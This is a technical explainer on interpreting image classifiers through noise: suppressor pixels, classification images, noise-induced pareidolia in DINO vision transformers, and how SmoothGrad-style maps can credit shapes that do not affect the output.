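Some pixels help a classifier although they contain no information about the class by themselves. Suppose one pixel contains the class signal $s$ plus background brightness $b$, and another contains only the background:

$$x_1 = s + b, \qquad x_2 = b, \qquad f = x_1 - x_2 = s$$

The classifier subtracts the second pixel, $x_2$, to remove the background. Statisticians call such a pixel a suppressor variable. If $s = 1$ and $b = 3$, the pixel values are 4 and 3 and the class score is 1. SmoothGrad gives the pixels attributions of 1 and −1 at any noise level. Integrated gradients averaged over zero-mean noise baselines gives them 4 and −3, and these attributions grow in magnitude with the background brightness even though the score stays at 1.

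Clark, Wilming and Haufe built a benchmark around such pixels in *XAI-TRIS* (2023). Its images are 64 by 64 pixels and contain T-shaped or L-shaped blocks on one of three backgrounds: independent Gaussian noise, Gaussian noise blurred until nearby pixels were similar, or ImageNet photographs. With blurred noise, the pixels around a shape reveal the background underneath it, so a network can use them to cancel that background. Clark and colleagues tested 16 attribution methods on a linear classifier and two kinds of neural network.

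The maps were usually worse on blurred noise than on independent noise, with more attribution falling outside the shapes. When the shapes could move and rotate on a blurred background, a simple edge filter beat nearly all the attribution methods, because sharp shapes are easy to detect against a smooth background.

The comparison between backgrounds is flawed because Clark and colleagues adjusted the strength of the shapes separately for each one. Moving shapes had a weight of 0.575 in the mixture with independent noise but only 0.375 with blurred noise. Some of the decline may therefore come from fainter shapes. Using the same strength on both backgrounds would isolate the effect of the suppressor pixels.

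Researchers also disagree about what counts as an error. Clark and colleagues call a feature important only if it is statistically related to the class, so any attribution to $x_2$ is a false positive. But the classifier uses $x_2$, and raising it by 1 lowers the score by 1. A map that left it out would hide part of the calculation from an engineer who needs to know how the network will behave under different lighting. However, a doctor looking for signs of disease could mistake background for a lesion if the map gave such a pixel a high attribution. Replacing $x_2$ with zero-mean noise does not resolve the disagreement, because the rise in the average score from 1 to 4 confirms only that the classifier uses the pixel, not that the pixel is statistically related to the class.

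## What a classifier reports when it is shown only noise

A classification image explains the answers of an observer, either a person or a network, using only noise. A researcher shows the observer thousands of noise images and asks whether each one contains a target, such as a face. None of them does, but the observer still answers "yes" to some. Averaging those images brings out the accidental patterns that led to the "yes" answers.

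### Sorting and averaging the noise

The basic method has three steps:

1. Show the observer $N$ images of independent Gaussian noise around mid-grey.
2. Sort the noise patterns by the observer's answer.
3. Average each group pixel by pixel and subtract one average from the other:

$$c = \bar n_{\text{yes}} - \bar n_{\text{no}}$$

As when noise is weighted by the class score, the noise cancels out at pixels that don't affect the answer, and pixels whose brightness makes "yes" more likely get positive values.

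The result is easiest to interpret for a linear observer, which has a template $w$ and answers "yes" when the weighted sum $w\cdot n$ exceeds a threshold. Independent Gaussian noise varies equally in every direction, so sorting the images by $w\cdot n$ can shift their average only along $w$. Let $p$ be the share of "yes" answers, $t$ the threshold in standard deviations of the weighted sum, and $\varphi$ the standard normal density. Then with enough images,

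$$c = \sigma\,\frac{\varphi(t)}{p(1-p)}\,\frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

The classification image is therefore a scaled copy of the template, plus random error. When half the answers are "yes", the copy has a length of about 1.6σ. For $N$ images of $d$ pixels each, the error has a length of about $2\sigma\sqrt{d/N}$. With images of 28 × 28 pixels, the error is slightly larger than the copy after 1,000 images, about a third as large after 10,000 and 3.5 per cent as large after a million.

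For a nonlinear observer, $c$ still has an exact meaning. Let $P(x)$ be the share of "yes" answers when noise is added to an image $x$. The identity behind the estimates from outputs alone gives

$$c = \frac{\sigma^2}{p(1-p)}\,\nabla P(x) \quad\text{at } x = \text{mid-grey}$$

This is a gradient at a blank image, averaged over noise. A network may respond quite differently to the same pixels in a photograph.

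Nonlinearity can also make the average misleading. Suppose a detector outputs "yes" when there is a bright bar on the left or on the right. Its classification image contains both bars, although either one is enough. If the bar can be in a hundred places, the average contains a hundred faint copies, which may not form a recognizable pattern.

A detector that accepts a pattern in either polarity, bright on dark or dark on bright, has a classification image of zero because the two cases cancel. The variance of the accepted noise images still reveals the pattern. If the detector accepts an image whenever the sum of its pixels, weighted by the template, is more than one standard deviation from zero, the accepted images have 2.5 times the normal variance along the template. Murray's review *Classification images* (2011) covers methods for detecting such effects, including second-order kernels,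 which measure how pairs of pixels jointly affect the response.

Human observers are also nonlinear. Conrey and Gold (2009) found that people recognised patterns in noise more efficiently than linear classification images predicted. Neri (2015) argues that even the basic steps of human vision cannot be reduced to template matching.

### People who saw letters and faces in static

In *Superstitious Perceptions Reveal Properties of Internal Representations* (2003), Gosselin and Schyns showed a few people white noise over many sessions. In one experiment, the observers firmly believed they saw the letter S. In the other, they believed they saw a smile, but there the noise covered a face with its mouth missing, so part of the structure was real. Gosselin and Schyns used the answers to reconstruct the patterns that the observers associated with an S and a smile.

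A later experiment by Smith, Gosselin and Schyns (2012) removed the face as well. Discover magazine reports that five volunteers each judged more than 10,000 grids of random black and white squares after being told that half contained a hidden face. They reported a face in 44 per cent of the grids and were shocked to learn that there had been none. According to the psychology site cogsci.nl, the five people's classification images showed reasonably clear outlines of faces.

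In *Faces in the mist*, Rieth, Lee and colleagues (2011) used far more people and far fewer images. They recruited 699 students for three experiments and showed each the same 480 noise images. The noise consisted of dark blobs of three sizes at random positions, because independent pixel noise would have required many more trials.

The students began with 40 easy images and 40 harder ones, half of which contained a real target. They then saw 40 images of pure noise, followed by the 480 used in the analysis. Rieth and colleagues didn't tell them that the targets had stopped, and encouraged them to report a target about half the time. Across all the students, the false detection rates were 32 per cent for faces, 36 per cent for letters and 36 per cent for faces when every image included an oval outline. The table leaves out the students whom Rieth and colleagues excluded for missing most of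 the easy targets or reporting almost nothing in the noise.

| Task | Students | False detections during easy training | False detections in the 480 noise images | Dark areas linked to a detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 173 | 5% | 39% | Scattered patches, more on the left |
| Letters | 188 | 7% | 38% | Patches at the centre |
| Faces, with an oval outline | 201 | 3% | 41% | Rough eyes, nose and mouth |

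False detections rose about eightfold in the first task, although the kind of noise was the same. The rate therefore depends heavily on what people expect to find, so it doesn't measure how face-like the noise is.

The many-positions problem may explain the scattered result for faces without an oval. Rieth and colleagues suggest that people saw face-like patterns all over the image, so the average mixed faces in different places. They acknowledge that each person may instead have expected faces in one place. *Stimulus Requirements for Face Perception*, another study of faces in pure noise, inferred a similar basic template of internal features.

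Using the same 480 images for everyone meant that recruiting more people couldn't average out the peculiarities of those images. Rieth and colleagues therefore turned the images upside down for some students. In the letter task, this reversed the difference between left and right, so that difference came from the images. In both face tasks, the bias to the left remained. The researchers also shuffled the answers among the images 5,000 times to measure how strong a pattern chance alone would produce. This check is especially useful with blobs, because even an average of randomly chosen blob images has smooth patches that can look meaningful.

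Some false detections may not depend on the noise. In *Superstitious Perception* (2019), Laflamme and Enns asked people to search for a target in white noise actively or passively. The passive group's false detections correlated with chance evidence for the target in the noise, but the active group's did not. A convolutional network doing the same task behaved more like the passive group, and its classification images showed the target's shape.

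### A network that classified most noise as an 8

Borji and Lin (2019), in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, applied the method to trained classifiers. One, a small convolutional network, classified 99.2 per cent of handwritten test digits correctly. Another, a linear classifier (logistic regression), classified 92.5 per cent correctly. Neither had a "no digit" option, so each had to assign every noise image to a digit. In the text, Borji and Lin put the number of noise images at one million, but the counts they print for each classifier add up to ten million.

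| Digit | Noise images, convolutional network | Noise images, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,872 | 1,224,753 |
| 1 | 326 | 1,667 |
| 2 | 605,723 | 2,285,769 |
| 3 | 213,157 | 474,457 |
| 4 | 7,817 | 456 |
| 5 | 5,779 | 275,214 |
| 6 | 2,856 | 5,601,765 |
| 7 | 1,700 | 130,748 |
| 8 | 9,151,544 | 5,139 |
| 9 | 7,226 | 32 |

The convolutional network classified 92 per cent of the noise as 8, while logistic regression classified 56 per cent as 6 and only 0.05 per cent as 8, so the preference for a particular digit comes largely from the classifier. Borji and Lin suggest that 8 was so common because it shares a lot of structure with other digits, but that can't be the whole explanation, since it would apply to both classifiers.

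Borji and Lin averaged the noise images assigned to each digit, without subtracting the rest. For the convolutional network, the averages for 0 to 7 were easy to recognise. When they fed the ten averages back in, the network classified all of them correctly except the 8, which it classified as 2. The failure is less surprising given that the network had classified most of the noise as 8. All the noise together averages to flat grey, so the average for 8 has to be a faint negative of the average for the rest, at about 9 per cent of its strength. Most of the rest was classified as 2.

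The averages for logistic regression didn't look like digits, and neither did those for two other types of network. Borji and Lin take this as a hint that convolutional networks extract features in the way human vision does. Their own test of the averages gives a reason for caution. They used each set as templates, assigning every test digit to the average it matched best:

| Templates | Test digits classified correctly |
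|---|---|
| Noise averages, convolutional network | 25.8% |
| Noise averages, logistic regression | 47.6% |
| Average training image of each digit | 63.1% |
| Weights of logistic regression | 83.8% |

As templates, the averages that people could not recognise worked almost twice as well as the recognisable ones. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional network's noise averages also looked nothing like the objects, but used as templates they still classified 23.7 per cent of the photographs correctly, compared with the 10 per cent expected by chance.

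#### Adding signal to the noise

Borji and Lin also mixed noise with real digits, using networks trained to separate 1 from 7 or 5 from 6. Each stimulus was

$$\gamma s + (1-\gamma)n$$

where $s$ is a digit, $n$ is noise and γ is the digit's share of the mixture. To calculate the classification image, they averaged only the noise part, so the digits themselves could not appear in it:

$$c = (\bar n^{12} + \bar n^{22}) - (\bar n^{11} + \bar n^{21})$$

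The first number in each superscript is the digit class shown, and the second is the network's answer. With about ten million trials, the template was clearest at γ = 0.3 and faded as the share of noise grew. With noise alone, it was faint but still similar. A little real signal can therefore make the template easier to see, but the template then reflects how the network separates noisy digits, which may differ from how it sorts pure noise.

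Another test measured how often the ten-digit network answered with a chosen digit when shown fresh noise mixed with the average for that digit. The share was 10 per cent for noise alone, 21 per cent for an equal mixture and 67 per cent when the average made up 80 per cent of the mixture. The averages push the network towards the intended answer, but only weakly unless they make up most of the image.

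#### How many images, and what kind of noise

Borji and Lin report that the averages, including the one for the digit 1, start to look like digits after about 10,000 noise images. This is hard to reconcile with their counts. At the rates from those counts, 10,000 images would include about four classified as 0 and usually none classified as 1.

Large photographs are much harder. Borji and Lin tested several ImageNet networks with a million noise images each. GoogLeNet put all of them into one of its 1,000 classes, and ResNet-152 left 564 classes empty. Used as templates, ResNet-152's class averages of the noise classified 0.18 per cent of 50,000 photographs correctly, compared with 0.1 per cent by chance. This was a severe test, because the noise images were only 32 pixels wide and the networks had been trained on images 224 pixels wide.

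Using noise that already contains faint structure reduces the number of images needed. Borji and Lin built such noise from patterns of edges found in the training images, and the averages looked more like the target classes. With noise from a briefly trained image generator, about 100 samples were enough for digits. But some of the structure in these averages comes from the noise. Correlated noise multiplies the template by the noise covariance, which can turn a template of scattered pixels into smooth strokes. Recognisable digits are therefore weaker evidence about the classifier than they would be with independent noise.

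The most practical result is that an engineer could use noise to find a hidden trigger in a tampered network without having any image that contains the trigger. Borji and Lin put a small x-shaped mark in the corner of half the training images of 0 and labelled the marked images as 1. The trained network classified clean digits almost perfectly but classified marked zeros as 1. Its noise averages showed strong activity where the mark had been, more clearly than the average gradient did.

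### Vision transformers with a pattern of their own

Noise can also expose structure in networks that aren't classifiers. *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic* (Lin, Qin and colleagues, 2026) studies DINO and its successors DINOv2 and DINOv3, which learn from images without labels. These networks compute a list of numbers, called features, for each patch of an image. Software can find an object by grouping patches with similar features.

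White noise has no objects and no relation between one patch and the next. Even so, the features formed smooth patterns across the image, faintly in DINO and strongly in its successors. Lin and colleagues call this pareidolia, the word for seeing faces in clouds. To measure it, they fed each network eight noise images and subtracted the average over patches from each response, leaving $R_1,\dots,R_8$. They then compared the average response to four of the images with the average response to the other four:

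$$\kappa = \frac{\big\langle \tfrac14\sum_{i=1}^{4}R_i,\ \tfrac14\sum_{i=5}^{8}R_i\big\rangle}{\tfrac18\sum_{i=1}^{8}\lVert R_i\rVert^2}$$

The numerator multiplies matching entries of the two averages and adds up the products. Anything specific to one noise image tends to cancel in this sum, so κ is the share of the response that does not depend on the noise image. It is 0 if the responses have nothing in common and 1 if the network responds identically to every noise image.

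Lin and colleagues also ran TokenCut, a program that uses the features to draw a box around the main object, on 50 new noise images and on photographs from the VOC07 dataset. A box counted as correct if it overlapped a true object by at least half. These are the results for the medium-sized networks:

| Network | κ | Boxes on 50 noise images | Correct boxes on photographs | Correct after correction |
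|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 0.20 | Scattered | 68.7% | Not applied |
| DINOv2 | 0.75 | The same box on 46 | 47.7% | 65.4% |
| DINOv3 | 0.96 | The same box on all 50 | 42.5% | 68.1% |

In DINOv3, 96 per cent of the response to noise was therefore the same every time. The directions in feature space that produce this fixed pattern are only 2 per cent of the total, but they also account for 65 per cent of the differences between patches in photographs. In DINOv2, 8 per cent of the directions account for 53 per cent of those differences, so TokenCut can treat two patches as similar because of the network's own pattern, whatever the patches contain.

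The correction needs no training and only one noise image:

1. Compute the features of all patches in the noise image, and find the directions along which they vary most.
2. Draw each direction as a map over the patches. Starting with the strongest, keep the directions in which neighbouring patches have clearly similar values, and stop at the first that fails.
3. In every photograph, shrink the features along each direction kept, by the factor $\sqrt{\lambda_{\text{rest}}/\lambda_j}$. Here $\lambda_j$ is the variance of direction $j$ on the noise, and $\lambda_{\text{rest}}$ is the median variance of the directions not kept.

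This correction improved object finding for all six DINOv2 and DINOv3 networks on all three photograph datasets, by 15 to 32 percentage points. Shrinking the same number of random directions didn't help. The corrected networks came close to the older DINO but did not clearly beat it, so the correction mostly restores an ability that DINO already had.

The cause appears to be a training task in which the network predicts the features of hidden patches from the visible ones. Among 24 networks, κ was 0.48 to 0.96 for those trained with such a task and 0.08 to 0.24 for those trained only to match whole images. Lin and colleagues also trained two small networks that differed only in whether their training included this task. The network trained with it had the stronger pattern and was worse at finding objects, but it was better at recognising classes (69.7 per cent accuracy against 66.3).

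The comparison with human pareidolia is looser than the name suggests. People reported a face in some noise images but not in others, and the classification image depends on that difference, whereas DINOv3 responds in nearly the same way to all noise. Its pattern of smooth waves across the image could be a record of where each patch is, but Lin and colleagues think it more likely reflects learned expectations about what patches contain. An existing method that removes position information raised DINOv3's score only from 42.5 to 56.0 per cent, so position that is easy to read from the features can't be the whole explanation.

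The shape of the pattern also matters less than its strength. When Lin and colleagues added DINOv3's pattern to DINO's features, DINO became about as bad at finding objects as DINOv3. Adding a version shuffled across the patches, which destroyed the pattern's shape, did just as much harm.

### From the average back to a single image

A structured average shows which pattern moves the observer towards an answer, but not whether any particular image contains that pattern, even an image that went into the average. Suppose a linear observer answers "yes" to half of all noise images of 28 × 28 pixels. In an accepted image, the template accounts for an average of 1/784 (0.13 per cent) of the noise's squared length, the same as any other direction. Selection affects only the sign of the template's component, which is slightly positive in every accepted image. Averaging thousands of accepted images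 preserves that component and cancels the rest of the noise.

Noise images that receive a rare label must match its template more closely than those that receive a common one, but the match is still weak. The convolutional network classified only 326 of ten million noise images as 1. If it were a linear observer, the template would account for about 2 per cent of the squared length of those images. Each image would look like static to a person, even though their average looks like a 1.

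Using uncorrected features from DINOv2 and DINOv3, TokenCut missed the object in 34 to 58 per cent of the VOC07 photographs, depending on the network, because it drew a large box along two edges of the picture. With DINOv3, it drew such a box on every noise image. Anyone who gets a box like this, or a suspiciously smooth map, can run the same software on a few images of pure noise. If the shape appears there too, it is not evidence of anything in the photograph.

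## How noise makes an unrelated shape look like the target feature

A noise-averaged map can highlight a shape that has no effect on the network's output in the clean image. This can happen when the shape partly matches the pattern that switches on one of the network's detectors. The match is too weak to switch the detector on by itself, but in some noisy copies of the image, the noise strengthens the match enough to do so. The gradient for each of those copies contains the detector's whole pattern, so the averaged map can show the target feature where the image contains only the unrelated shape.

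### A detector that sums sixteen pixels

Take a detector that adds up a 4 × 4 patch of pixels and responds only to totals above 10:

$$f(x) = \max(0,\ t\cdot x - 10)$$

The template $t$ has a weight of 1 for each of the 16 pixels and 0 everywhere else. Lit pixels have the value 1 and dark ones 0. The target feature lights all 16 pixels, so its total is 16 and its score is 6. An unrelated shape, such as the corner of a window frame, lights six of them. Its total is 6, so its score is zero, the same as a blank patch.

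The plain gradient is $t$ when the total is above 10 and zero when it is below. The gradient map therefore correctly shows the whole template for the target and nothing for the shape or the blank patch.

Now add independent Gaussian noise to every pixel. The noise in the total has a standard deviation of 4σ. The shape needs an extra 4 to reach the threshold, and it gets it in a share $\Phi\big((6-10)/4\sigma\big)$ of the noisy copies, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The gradient is $t$ in those copies and zero in the rest, so on average

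$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla f(x+\varepsilon)\big] = t\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{t\cdot x - 10}{4\sigma}\right)$$

These are the resulting scores for each of the 16 pixels:

| Noise level σ | Target | Unrelated shape | Blank patch | Shape's credit as a share of the target's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.999 | 0.023 | less than 0.001 | 2% |
| 1 | 0.933 | 0.159 | 0.006 | 17% |
| 2 | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.106 | 40% |

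The noise level changes the strength of the pattern but not its form. All 16 pixels get the same score, including the ten that the shape leaves dark, so the map shows a complete target even though the image has only six lit pixels. The blank patch, which serves as the control, gets almost no credit at σ = 1, so the credit there depends on the shape. At σ = 2 the blank patch gets about a third as much credit as the shape, so noise alone often triggers the detector.

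Most software rescales each map to its own highest scores, which can hide how weak the credit for the shape is. When σ = 1, the shape would appear at 17 per cent of the target's brightness in a picture that contains both. In a picture with only the shape, the false template would be the brightest thing in the map and would look just like a real target.

### The same shape under other methods

Weighting noise by the class score estimates the same average gradient, so it has the same error. Multiplying the gradient by the clean image removes the ten dark pixels from the map. The map then shows the shape itself, which still gets 17 per cent as much credit as the target at σ = 1.

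Integrated gradients with independent noise baselines does better because completeness makes the attributions sum to the shape's score minus the average score of the baselines. The shape scores 0 and pure noise averages 0.008 at σ = 1, so the attributions sum to −0.008 and cannot add up to a convincing target. But integrated gradients has a related weakness that does not depend on noise. In *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, Murphy and Shrestha (2026) moved a bump in a two-variable function around a circle, far from the point they were explaining. The attributions changed substantially whenever the bump crossed the line from the baseline to that point.

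Image-centred baselines do worst on this example. Their attributions sum to the clean score minus the smoothed score. At σ = 1, this difference is −0.333 for the unrelated shape and −0.117 for the target, each divided equally among 16 pixels. A map of absolute attributions would therefore show the unrelated shape nearly three times as bright as the target.

### Which features of real networks matter

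The detector is an illustration, and its noise levels are high. At σ = 0.2, the top of the range that Smilkov and colleagues recommended, the six-pixel shape gets less than a millionth of the target's credit. Several features of real networks and methods could make the effect larger:

- **Near misses.** A shape that lights nine of the 16 pixels still scores zero on the clean image, but gets 11 per cent of the target's credit at σ = 0.2.
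- **Smooth noise.** If the noise brightens or darkens all 16 pixels together, the standard deviation of the total rises from 4σ to 16σ. The original six-pixel shape then also gets 11 per cent at σ = 0.2.
- **Repeated detectors.** A convolutional network applies the same detector at every position, so a picture offers many places for a partial match.

Other factors should make the effect smaller. Independent noise averages out over a large template. If the patch measures 16 × 16 pixels and the threshold and the shape grow in proportion, the shape's share at σ = 1 falls from 17 per cent to 0.003 per cent. Real detectors also have negative weights, so a shape that is bright where the template is dark scores further below the threshold.

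Training a network with added noise also makes its detectors less likely to respond to noise. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) reports that networks trained this way become less sensitive to changes that make an image unrealistic. Smilkov and colleagues found that this training made maps cleaner, and that combining it with SmoothGrad worked best.

A false template can mislead people only if they recognise it. Borji and Lin's noise templates were recognisable for digits but not for CIFAR-10 objects, so a false attribution in a photograph classifier might look like a vague patch of texture.

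### The nearest published cases

No published study appears to show noise alone turning an unrelated shape into the target feature in an image classifier's attribution map. The closest case is in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* by Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021). They built images from two blocks of 28 × 28 pixels, one above the other. One block contained a handwritten 0 or 1, which determined the class, and the other contained a square with two diagonals, which was the same for both classes. The digit was placed at random in the top or bottom block.

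The networks reached 99.99 per cent accuracy, and blacking out the square changed almost none of their predictions. SmoothGrad still highlighted the square as well as the digit, in both a two-layer network and a ResNet-18. Shah and colleagues used noise levels of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5.

The plain gradient highlighted the square too, so noise was not the cause. Shah and colleagues attribute the highlighting to "feature leakage", in which a map for one image also marks places where the evidence appears in other images. When they always put the digit at the top, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad highlighted only the digit. They also prove that leakage can occur in a simplified version of the task. For a very wide network with one hidden layer, there is an optimal classifier whose gradient is equally large in every block where the signal could appear, and zero in blocks where it never does. The detectors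 in that classifier are already active without added noise, so its map shows the template in the wrong places.

Networks trained to resist adversarial changes provide a better test of noise, because their plain gradients highlighted only the digit. If noise could easily set off the detector at the square's position, SmoothGrad should have highlighted the square again, but it didn't. This is evidence against a strong effect of noise in those networks, although Shah and colleagues judged these maps by eye.

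Their theory still allows noise to give credit to an empty position. For the simplified task with one pixel per block, they conjecture that adversarial training produces detectors with a threshold at one third of the signal's strength. The plain gradient of that classifier marks only the true position. The patch calculation, applied to the same classifier, would give an empty position that could hold the signal about 10 per cent of the true position's credit at σ = 0.2, and 55 per cent at σ = 0.5. The experiment may not have shown this effect because its digits are large, and independent noise averages out over many pixels.

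Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) show in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* that noise-averaged gradients can contain a target's features when the image doesn't. They started from unrelated ImageNet photographs and repeatedly changed the pixels in the direction of the gradient for a randomly chosen class, averaged over 20 noisy copies at σ = 0.5. Recognisable features of that class appeared. More noise tended to produce one coherent object, while less noise scattered parts of the object around the picture. An ordinary network without smoothing produced only grain.

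This demonstration differs from a misleading attribution map because the features built up over many steps, which changed the pixel values by up to about 0.1 on average on a scale from 0 to 1. Kaur and colleagues also trained the smoothed network on noisy images, so comparing it with an ordinary network does not isolate the effect of averaging.

### Telling false resemblance from other errors

An unexpected shape in a map may have several causes, and each behaves differently when the user changes the image or the noise.

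| Cause of the high scores | Remove the shape from the clean image | Reduce the noise to zero | Repeat with fresh noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network uses the shape | Class score changes | Credit usually remains | Same place |
| The network uses the shape, but its response has saturated | Class score changes | Credit disappears | Same place |
| Noise completes a partial match | No change | Credit disappears | Same place, given enough copies |
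| Feature leakage in the plain gradient | Little or no change | Credit remains | Same place |
| Random error from too few copies | No change | Error disappears, but the gradient's own grain returns | Different pixels |

Saturation is the easiest case to confuse with false resemblance. For example, the function $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ has saturated at $x = 2$. With noise, its average gradient there is $\Phi(-1/\sigma)$, which equals the score of the unrelated shape's pixels at every noise level. SmoothGrad therefore gives the saturated feature and the shape the same scores, although only the saturated feature should get credit. Only the clean output distinguishes them. Setting $x$ to 0 lowers the function's output from 1 to 0, while removing the shape leaves the detector's output at 0.

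Random error can also look like a weak match. With 50 noisy copies at σ = 0.5, the six-pixel shape sets off the detector about once on average. Roughly a third of such maps would show nothing, and the rest would show the full template at varying strengths. A shape that appears in one run but not the next may therefore come from a partial match that needs more copies to measure.

Some maps highlight a shape simply because it has sharp edges. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs. A translucent watermark appeared mostly on dogs in the training images for some networks, equally often on cats and dogs for others, and not at all for others. They tested five attribution methods, not including SmoothGrad. The presence of a watermark in a test image explained more than 45 per cent of the variation in how much importance the methods assigned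 to the marked area, while whether the watermark had been a clue to the class during training explained at most 3 per cent.

Some of that credit may be accurate, however, because the watermark slightly affected the output even of networks that had not learned to associate it with cats or dogs. The networks trained without watermarks scored 0.90 on clean test images and 0.87 when half the images had one, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

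### Is the map correct for the smoothed model?

One can argue that a signed SmoothGrad map contains no error, because it is the exact gradient of the smoothed model. In the patch example at σ = 1, the smoothed score is 0.33 for the shape and 0.008 for the blank patch, so the smoothed model does respond to the shape. Sarpong and Commey note that any formal properties of the smoothed model's gradient also hold for the signed map.

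The argument holds when the smoothed model is the one in use. Kaur and colleagues' classifier, for instance, makes its predictions by averaging over noise, so a gradient map of its averaged score explains the score it uses to make predictions. The argument can also help an engineer who wants to know which shapes nearly set off a false alarm in bad lighting or with a poor camera.

It fails when the map is meant to explain why an ordinary classifier gave a clean photograph its label, because that classifier gave the shape a score of zero. Murphy and Shrestha acknowledge this distinction in their method, Reveal-IG, which follows a path from broad noise to slight noise around the image. Its attributions add up to a change in the expected score under noise, not exactly to a change in the clean score.

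Even for the smoothed model, the gradient overstates what the shape contributes. Adding the shape to a blank patch raises the smoothed score by 0.33 at σ = 1, and adding the target raises it by 6.11. The shape contributes about 5 per cent as much as the target, but the map gives it 17 per cent. At σ = 2 the figures are 18 and 40 per cent. The map measures how much the score would rise if each pixel became slightly brighter, so it credits the ten dark pixels for brightness they don't have.

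Real networks show a similar gap between gradients and contributions. Murphy and Shrestha removed random groups of pixels from 1,000 ImageNet photographs and compared the change in the class score with the sum of the removed pixels' attributions. The correlation for SmoothGrad was −0.001 on ResNet-50 and −0.006 on a vision transformer. The plain gradient did no better, and Reveal-IG reached only 0.08. Like SmoothGrad's low insertion scores, these results are evidence against reading its maps as contributions, but they don't show that the gradients are wrong.

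Maps that average absolute gradients have no such defence.

### Responses that vanish on the full image

If a response to a shape appears only under noise, comparing it with the response on the full image should expose it. Lei You (2026), in *DECAF*, turns this comparison into a measurement:

1. Take two versions of an image that differ in one respect, such as the background, and record the difference $d$ between their scores.
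2. Start both versions from the same uninformative image, reveal them gradually, and record the difference in score at each stage.
3. If $d$ is large enough to matter, count the stage differences with the same sign as $d$ as evidence ($E$) and those with the opposite sign as contradiction ($C$). If $d$ is negligible, count them all as fragility ($F$).

The three parts add up to the total size of the response. In the patch example, $d = 0$ for the shape and a blank patch. Noise of σ = 1 produces a difference of 0.33 between them, all of which is fragility. The target and a blank patch differ by 6 without noise and by 6.11 with it, and this difference is evidence.

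One experiment used Gaussian noise to hide and reveal computer-drawn scenes in which properties such as the floor's colour and an object's shape could be changed separately. In 7.3 per cent of comparisons, a property with no effect on the final score produced a larger total response than a property with a real effect. In one network trained to recognise shapes, the response to the floor's colour was almost as large as the response to the object's shape. This comes close to false resemblance, but the experiment measured the response to a whole property of the scene, so it doesn't show where an attribution map would place the credit or whether the map would look like the target.

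The best-known result comes from testing 72 networks on photographs with swapped backgrounds. The final images stayed the same, but they were revealed either all at once from a blur or region by region. Revealing them region by region raised the total response by nearly 80 per cent. Evidence barely changed, while contradiction grew by a factor of about 1.8 and fragility by a factor of more than 4. Most networks therefore changed rank by total response (the correlation between the two rankings was 0.17 for random backgrounds), while the ranking by evidence was much steadier, at 0.86. Neither method used Gaussian noise, so the experiment shows only that how an image is revealed can create responses with no counterpart in the final result.

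DECAF's reported accuracy should be read with some caution. You tested whether fragility identifies pairs that have almost no final difference but react to other disturbances, such as blur or noise. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, fragility scored 0.878, the total response 0.433 and SmoothGrad 0.635. But for pairs with a negligible final difference, fragility equals the total response by definition, so the two should have ranked those pairs identically. The scores presumably include pairs with a real final difference, and fragility has an automatic advantage there because it is always zero for them. Fragility also doesn't identify a cause, since a partial match, an unrealistic image or a nearby decision boundary can each produce it.

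### Checks on a suspicious shape

Comparing the class score of the shape on a plain background, without noise, to the score of the background alone tests whether the shape is sufficient evidence for the class. If the two scores are equal, it is not, though it may still matter in combination with other pixels. For example, if a picture contains the six-pixel shape and also lights five other pixels of the patch, the total is 11 and the score is 1. The shape alone would score zero, but the detector would not have responded without it.

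**Removing the shape from the clean picture** catches the combination, because the score falls from 1 to 0. It can miss a shape that duplicates other evidence, so both tests are worth doing. Removal can also correct methods that don't use noise. *Seeing Through Distractions* (2026) describes a photograph of a flagpole in which the flag's marginal contribution to the class score was negative. Shapley values, which also count the flag's effect in partial versions of the picture, still gave it a large positive attribution of 3.76.

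The filling can mislead, as when grey patches made photographs look like jigsaw puzzles to a classifier. In *Discriminative Feature Attributions*, Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023) give the example of a camel picture, where covering the irrelevant sky with one colour could drastically change the prediction. They prove, under certain assumptions, that maps based on erasing pixels find the informative region only if the network tolerates the erasure of everything else. They propose adjusting the network until it does, but the map then explains the adjusted network. Trying several fillings avoids the need to adjust the network. If the score stays the same with all of them, the shape probably didn't matter.

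Simply removing part of an image is also a strong baseline. In You's ranking of image patches by their effect on ImageNet classifiers, comparing the clean image with a version missing one patch gave a rank correlation of 0.371 with the benchmark, against 0.379 for DECAF with nine stages and −0.015 for SmoothGrad. The benchmark removed patches in the same way, which favours simple removal. On a set of artificial birds, where the benchmark altered parts differently, removal scored 0.324 and DECAF 0.406.

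One check is to make maps at several noise levels, including zero, and display them on the same brightness scale. Credit that appears only with strong noise is suspect, but saturated features also behave this way. Ordinary networks' maps also change for other reasons. Bansal and colleagues found that changing σ from 0.2 to 0.1 or 0.3 altered SmoothGrad maps much more for ordinary networks than for robust ones.

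A **blank control** shows how much of the shape's credit comes from the noise and the detector alone. The shape is replaced with plain background, and the map is made again with the same noise patterns and brightness scale. In the patch example at σ = 2, a third of the shape's credit would remain, so only the other two thirds depend on the shape.

One check is to average the class score over the noisy copies and see whether it stays close to the clean score. One version of Reveal-IG does this automatically by choosing, for each image, the strongest noise that preserves at least 95 per cent of the clean class score. This rule excludes noise that destroys evidence for the class, but not noise that adds evidence. The patch detector's score for the target rises from 6 to 6.12 at σ = 1 and 7.05 at σ = 2, so every noise level passes. The problem shows in the score for the unrelated shape, which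 rises from 0 to 0.33 and then 1.58 at the same noise levels.
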